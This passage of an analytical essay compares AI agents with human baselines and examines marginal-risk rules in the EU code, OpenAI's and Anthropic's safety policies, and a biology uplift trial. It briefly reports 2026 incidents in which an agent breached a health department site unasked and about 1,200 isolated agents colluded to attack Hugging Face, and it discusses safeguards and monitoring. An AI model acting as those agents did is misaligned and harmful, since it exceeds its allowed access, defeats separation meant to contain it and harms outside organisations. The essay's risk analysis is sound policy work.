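Several people who responded to the 2026 incidents did not compare the agents with humans. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Marles said the Medicare data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", and that the concern was that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organization Transluce, whom The Next Web quotes, wanted AI to meet the standards of other high-risk scientific research. On that view, the relevant comparison is with a laboratory, which has to contain a dangerous virus no matter how many people fall ill elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded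 and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Investigators could answer all of these questions without a human baseline.

The argument for keeping the comparison is that people usually do the work if an agent does not. A regulator who looks only at the agent's failures may leave the work to people who do it worse, and people do fail, as the record at Services Australia shows. The most persuasive way to preserve the comparison is to split the agent's work into narrow tasks, each with its own baseline, such as clerks' error rates for paying bills or programmers' records of reverted code. Task boundaries would then limit an agent roughly as an operational design domain limits a self-driving car.

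This is a good idea for many purposes. A company that wants an agent only to match invoices with orders can test it on that task without knowing how the same model would behave on a hacking exercise. The split might even have captured the Medicare breach, which happened within one task, if the analyst's baseline had covered how people obtain data as well as whether their figures are right.

It works less well when harm arises between tasks. In this invented example, one agent handles a company's mail, software and payments.

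| Monthly losses | Human staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Writing software | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Paying bills | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Sum of the three tasks | $10,000 | $6,500 |
| Losses that arise between tasks | $500 | $6,000 |
| Total | $10,500 | $12,500 |

The agent beats the staff at every task and cuts the tasks' combined losses by 35%, yet the company loses 19% more overall. For example, a fraudster might write that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent correctly files the message under that supplier, and later pays the correct amount on time to the account in the file. Neither task contains an error by its own measure, but the fraudster gets the money. In the human office, one person reads the mail and another pays the bills, and the second phones the supplier before changing an account.

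The company could add tests for combinations of tasks, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three tasks form only three pairs, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Hardly any of these would have a record of human performance.

It would do better to split the agent as well as the accounts, with one agent for mail and another for payments, separate permissions for each, and a person who approves any change of bank details. Each task is then tested on something close to the real system. This loses some of the convenience of a general-purpose agent, but that seems worthwhile for payments.

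OpenAI had already tried to separate its agents in July. Each had its own narrow task and its own isolated computer, but about 1,200 of them still found a way to work together. A task-by-task record would have listed a series of failed hacking exercises and missed the attack on Hugging Face, which belonged to no single task. The separation can be made stronger, and OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the safety of the whole system would then depend on the barriers and the monitoring, and a clerk's error rate is not a baseline for those.

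A company could instead compare whole offices. It might choose 200 similar branches, assign agents to half of them at random, and count every loss for a year, whichever task it came from. This would catch common problems such as the redirected payments, but not a rare disaster. Even if none of the 100 branches with agents suffered one, the upper bound on its yearly probability would be about 3%, 20 times the break-even level for the 10-billion-dollar failure.

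## Marginal risk in the rules for frontier models

Companies and regulators mostly assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, by their marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock has a low marginal risk if every library has a book with the same instructions. Companies and regulators rarely compare frontier models with the people whose work the models might take over.

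### Harm added instead of harm reduced

The idea became prominent in the debate over open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model and often strip out its safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found too little research to tell how much risk these models add to existing technology. They proposed six steps for finding out, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

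1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defenses.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Marginal risk and a positive risk balance both compare two states of the world, but they require different results:

- Positive risk balance: harm with the machine < harm with the people it replaces
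- Marginal risk: harm with the model − harm without it ≤ a tolerated increase

Suppose criminals cause 1,000 units of harm a year with search engines and textbooks, 1,200 once companies sell access to closed AI models, and 1,210 after someone publishes an open one. Compared with closed models, the open model adds less than 1%, which a regulator might tolerate. But harm is 21% higher than before AI. The open model would reduce total harm only if it prevented more than 10 units elsewhere, for instance by helping defenders find security flaws.

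### What the rules compare models with

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that signs the code defines its own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. Under this absolute test, the company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

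A company can face less outside scrutiny if its model is about as safe as another model, or safer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company need not publish summaries of its safety documents for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, says the company may also skip independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies.

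OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new route. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. As the basis for this judgment, the framework lists the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not the model's benefits.

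OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The published framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, including its rules for Critical models, after finding that a model called Astra might already have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had. The threshold led OpenAI to pause work on Astra and introduce monitoring that adds about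 20% to the computing required.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines absolute thresholds, comparison with competitors and a weighing of benefits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated its strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of AI development.

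Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic must still assess the absolute risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by pointing to competitors' models, it must also explain how its own models compare. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

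| Rule | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help with known biological weapons | A novice with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic: help with novel biological weapons | A well-funded team with the best AI models of 2023 | Stronger protections |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Anthropic's own researchers and engineers | Stronger protections |
| OpenAI: adjusting to a competitor | The competitor's model and safeguards | Possibly weaker safeguards |
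| EU code: exemptions | A model that already complies | Less outside scrutiny |

Only the threshold for automated research compares a model with the workers it could replace. Matching human drivers brings a car closer to approval, but a model that matches Anthropic's researchers needs stronger protections, because it could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

### Laboratory work with and without AI

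Most estimates of marginal risk rely on tests of what a model knows. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured what people could do with that knowledge. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

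For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. The main outcome measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio or significance |
|---|---|---|---|
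| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |

The main result shows no sign that AI helped, but it is compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to a 162% rise. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

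Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it. AI probably helped somewhat, though participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

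Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are several generations old as of December 2026. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that newer models or specialized tools could remove. Some participants also got little help from the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. People who have worked with AI for years may do better.

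The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. These obstacles would stop many novices, so success in the trial overstates their ability to make a virus in practice. But AI might help novices overcome these obstacles, so leaving them out could also understate AI's marginal risk.

Even a precise result would apply only to the models available at the time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm an open model will eventually cause, because users can retrain it and weaken its protections. It recommends new evaluations when specified changes occur, though a company cannot recall published weights if the results get worse.

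### Many small increases

A rule that compares each model only with the one before it can let risk grow without limit. If each release may be riskier than the last by a small fraction *g*, the permitted risk after *n* releases is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times what it was at the start.

| Releases | Each up to 5% riskier | Each up to 10% riskier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
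| 24 | 3.2 times | 9.8 times |
| 36 | 5.8 times | 31 times |

If the industry as a whole makes one such release a month, it would reach the last row in three years. A 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe could grow to about 3% without any company raising it by more than 10% in a single release. The table shows only what the rule permits, since better safeguards and defenses could reduce the risk between releases.

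In practice, the steps could be much larger than 10%, because nobody can measure such small differences. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would miss a doubling of the odds about 64% of the time. A regulator who approved every model that showed no statistically significant increase would therefore approve many models that substantially increase the risk. Limiting the total increase to a doubling over 36 releases would require steps of less than 2%, which no current test could verify.

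GAMAB, the French rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the old one, forbids any increase in risk. A fixed baseline allows some increase but stops it from accumulating. If models are compared with the tools of 2021 or the AI of 2023, a model cannot pass just by resembling last month's. The European exemption can also prevent accumulation if the reference model has gone through a full evaluation. If one exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, small differences would add up unnoticed.

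Fixed baselines also become less useful over time. Eventually every new model will greatly outperform the tools of 2021, and the comparison will no longer distinguish the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. Developers will then have to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, which they cannot do by comparing models with the tools of 2021.

### When withholding a model prevents little harm

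Defenders of marginal comparisons reply that a company achieves little by withholding a model if people can get an equivalent elsewhere. Let *H* be the harm that misusers would do with the model, *s* the share of this harm that comes from people who would switch to a substitute, and *q* the substitute's usefulness to them as a fraction of the original's. Then:

Harm prevented by withholding = *H* × (1 − *s* × *q*)

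With *H* set at 100, the result varies widely:

| Available substitute | *s* | *q* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful and open to anyone | 95% | 100% | 5 |
| Equally useful, but its seller blocks many misusers | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Open to anyone, but half as useful | 95% | 50% | 52.5 |
| None | 0% | – | 100 |

The reply holds only in the first row. A substitute with a similar benchmark score does not necessarily belong there, because misusers also need access to it and a way around its safeguards. Even in that row, the first company to release such a model cannot rely on the argument. If a competitor is six months behind and the harm would be 100 units a year, waiting for the competitor prevents about 50 units and gives defenders six months to prepare.

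The reply can also be true for each company but misleading about the industry. Suppose five companies have released equivalent models that together enable 100 units of harm. Withdrawing any one model would prevent almost none of that harm, but withdrawing all five would prevent all of it. This supports Anthropic's view that the problem needs common rules, but it also means that a low marginal risk is not evidence that the industry is safe.

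Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If some competitors will soon have one and all of them can make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall safety or wait. Neither commitment covers the case where several companies are close together and one is careless, which is when the others are most tempted to copy it.

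Companies can still choose to wait. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If competitors soon offer equivalents to everyone, the pause will directly prevent little misuse. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one company's example can change what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that other companies became much more interested in Anthropic's practices after job candidates turned them down, citing those practices. This evidence is anecdotal, and a company may copy a popular policy more readily than a pause that costs it sales.

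Substitution can also favor release when the danger comes from an agent's own mistakes. If 1,000 customers would have 10 serious incidents with a competitor's agent and 6 with a new one, releasing the new agent prevents 4. This is a positive risk balance with another machine as the baseline. But if the release also attracts 1,000 customers who would otherwise have used no agent, they add 6 incidents, which raises the total from 10 to 12.

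### An absolute limit or a weighing of benefits

An absolute limit on risk does not depend on what competitors are doing. One way to set it is to borrow the thresholds of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per person as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The second threshold is ten times the lower limit that Junietz and colleagues give. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, with everyone equally at risk, a yearly probability above 8% would be unacceptable and one below 0.08% would be broadly acceptable.

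| Yearly risk per person | Expected deaths per year | Permitted yearly chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 0.08% |

At 8% a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe within a decade would be 57%, so a threshold designed for individual risk is far too lax here. The lower threshold is more plausible, but by the rule of three, demonstrating compliance from the record alone would take 3,750 years without a catastrophe.

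Developers therefore use capability thresholds instead, since they can test whether a model helps a novice but not whether the yearly risk is 0.08%. This leaves the acceptable risk unstated. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because it does not specify how much assurance is enough. A numerical limit would require a company to publish an estimate that others could dispute, though it would not make the estimate reliable.

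The alternative is to let benefits justify some risk. Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives a year through medical research but adds a 0.01% yearly chance of killing 10 million people. That chance amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the model saves a net 4,000 lives. If the chance is 0.05%, expected deaths rise to 5,000 and the gain disappears. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities to within a factor of five, so the result could easily have the wrong sign.

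If only lives are counted, the calculation resembles a positive risk balance that also includes the harm a model prevents. If profit or convenience also counts as a benefit, a model can pass despite a net increase in deaths, a trade-off that the German ethics commission ruled out for cars.

A company that weighs benefits against harms also has to measure both from the same baseline. Suppose a model's users would gain 300 units of benefit and its misusers would do 100 units of harm, but 95% of both would come from an equivalent model anyway. Releasing the model adds 15 units of benefit and 5 of harm, a ratio of three to one. A company that counted all the benefit but only the added harm would report a ratio of 60 to one.
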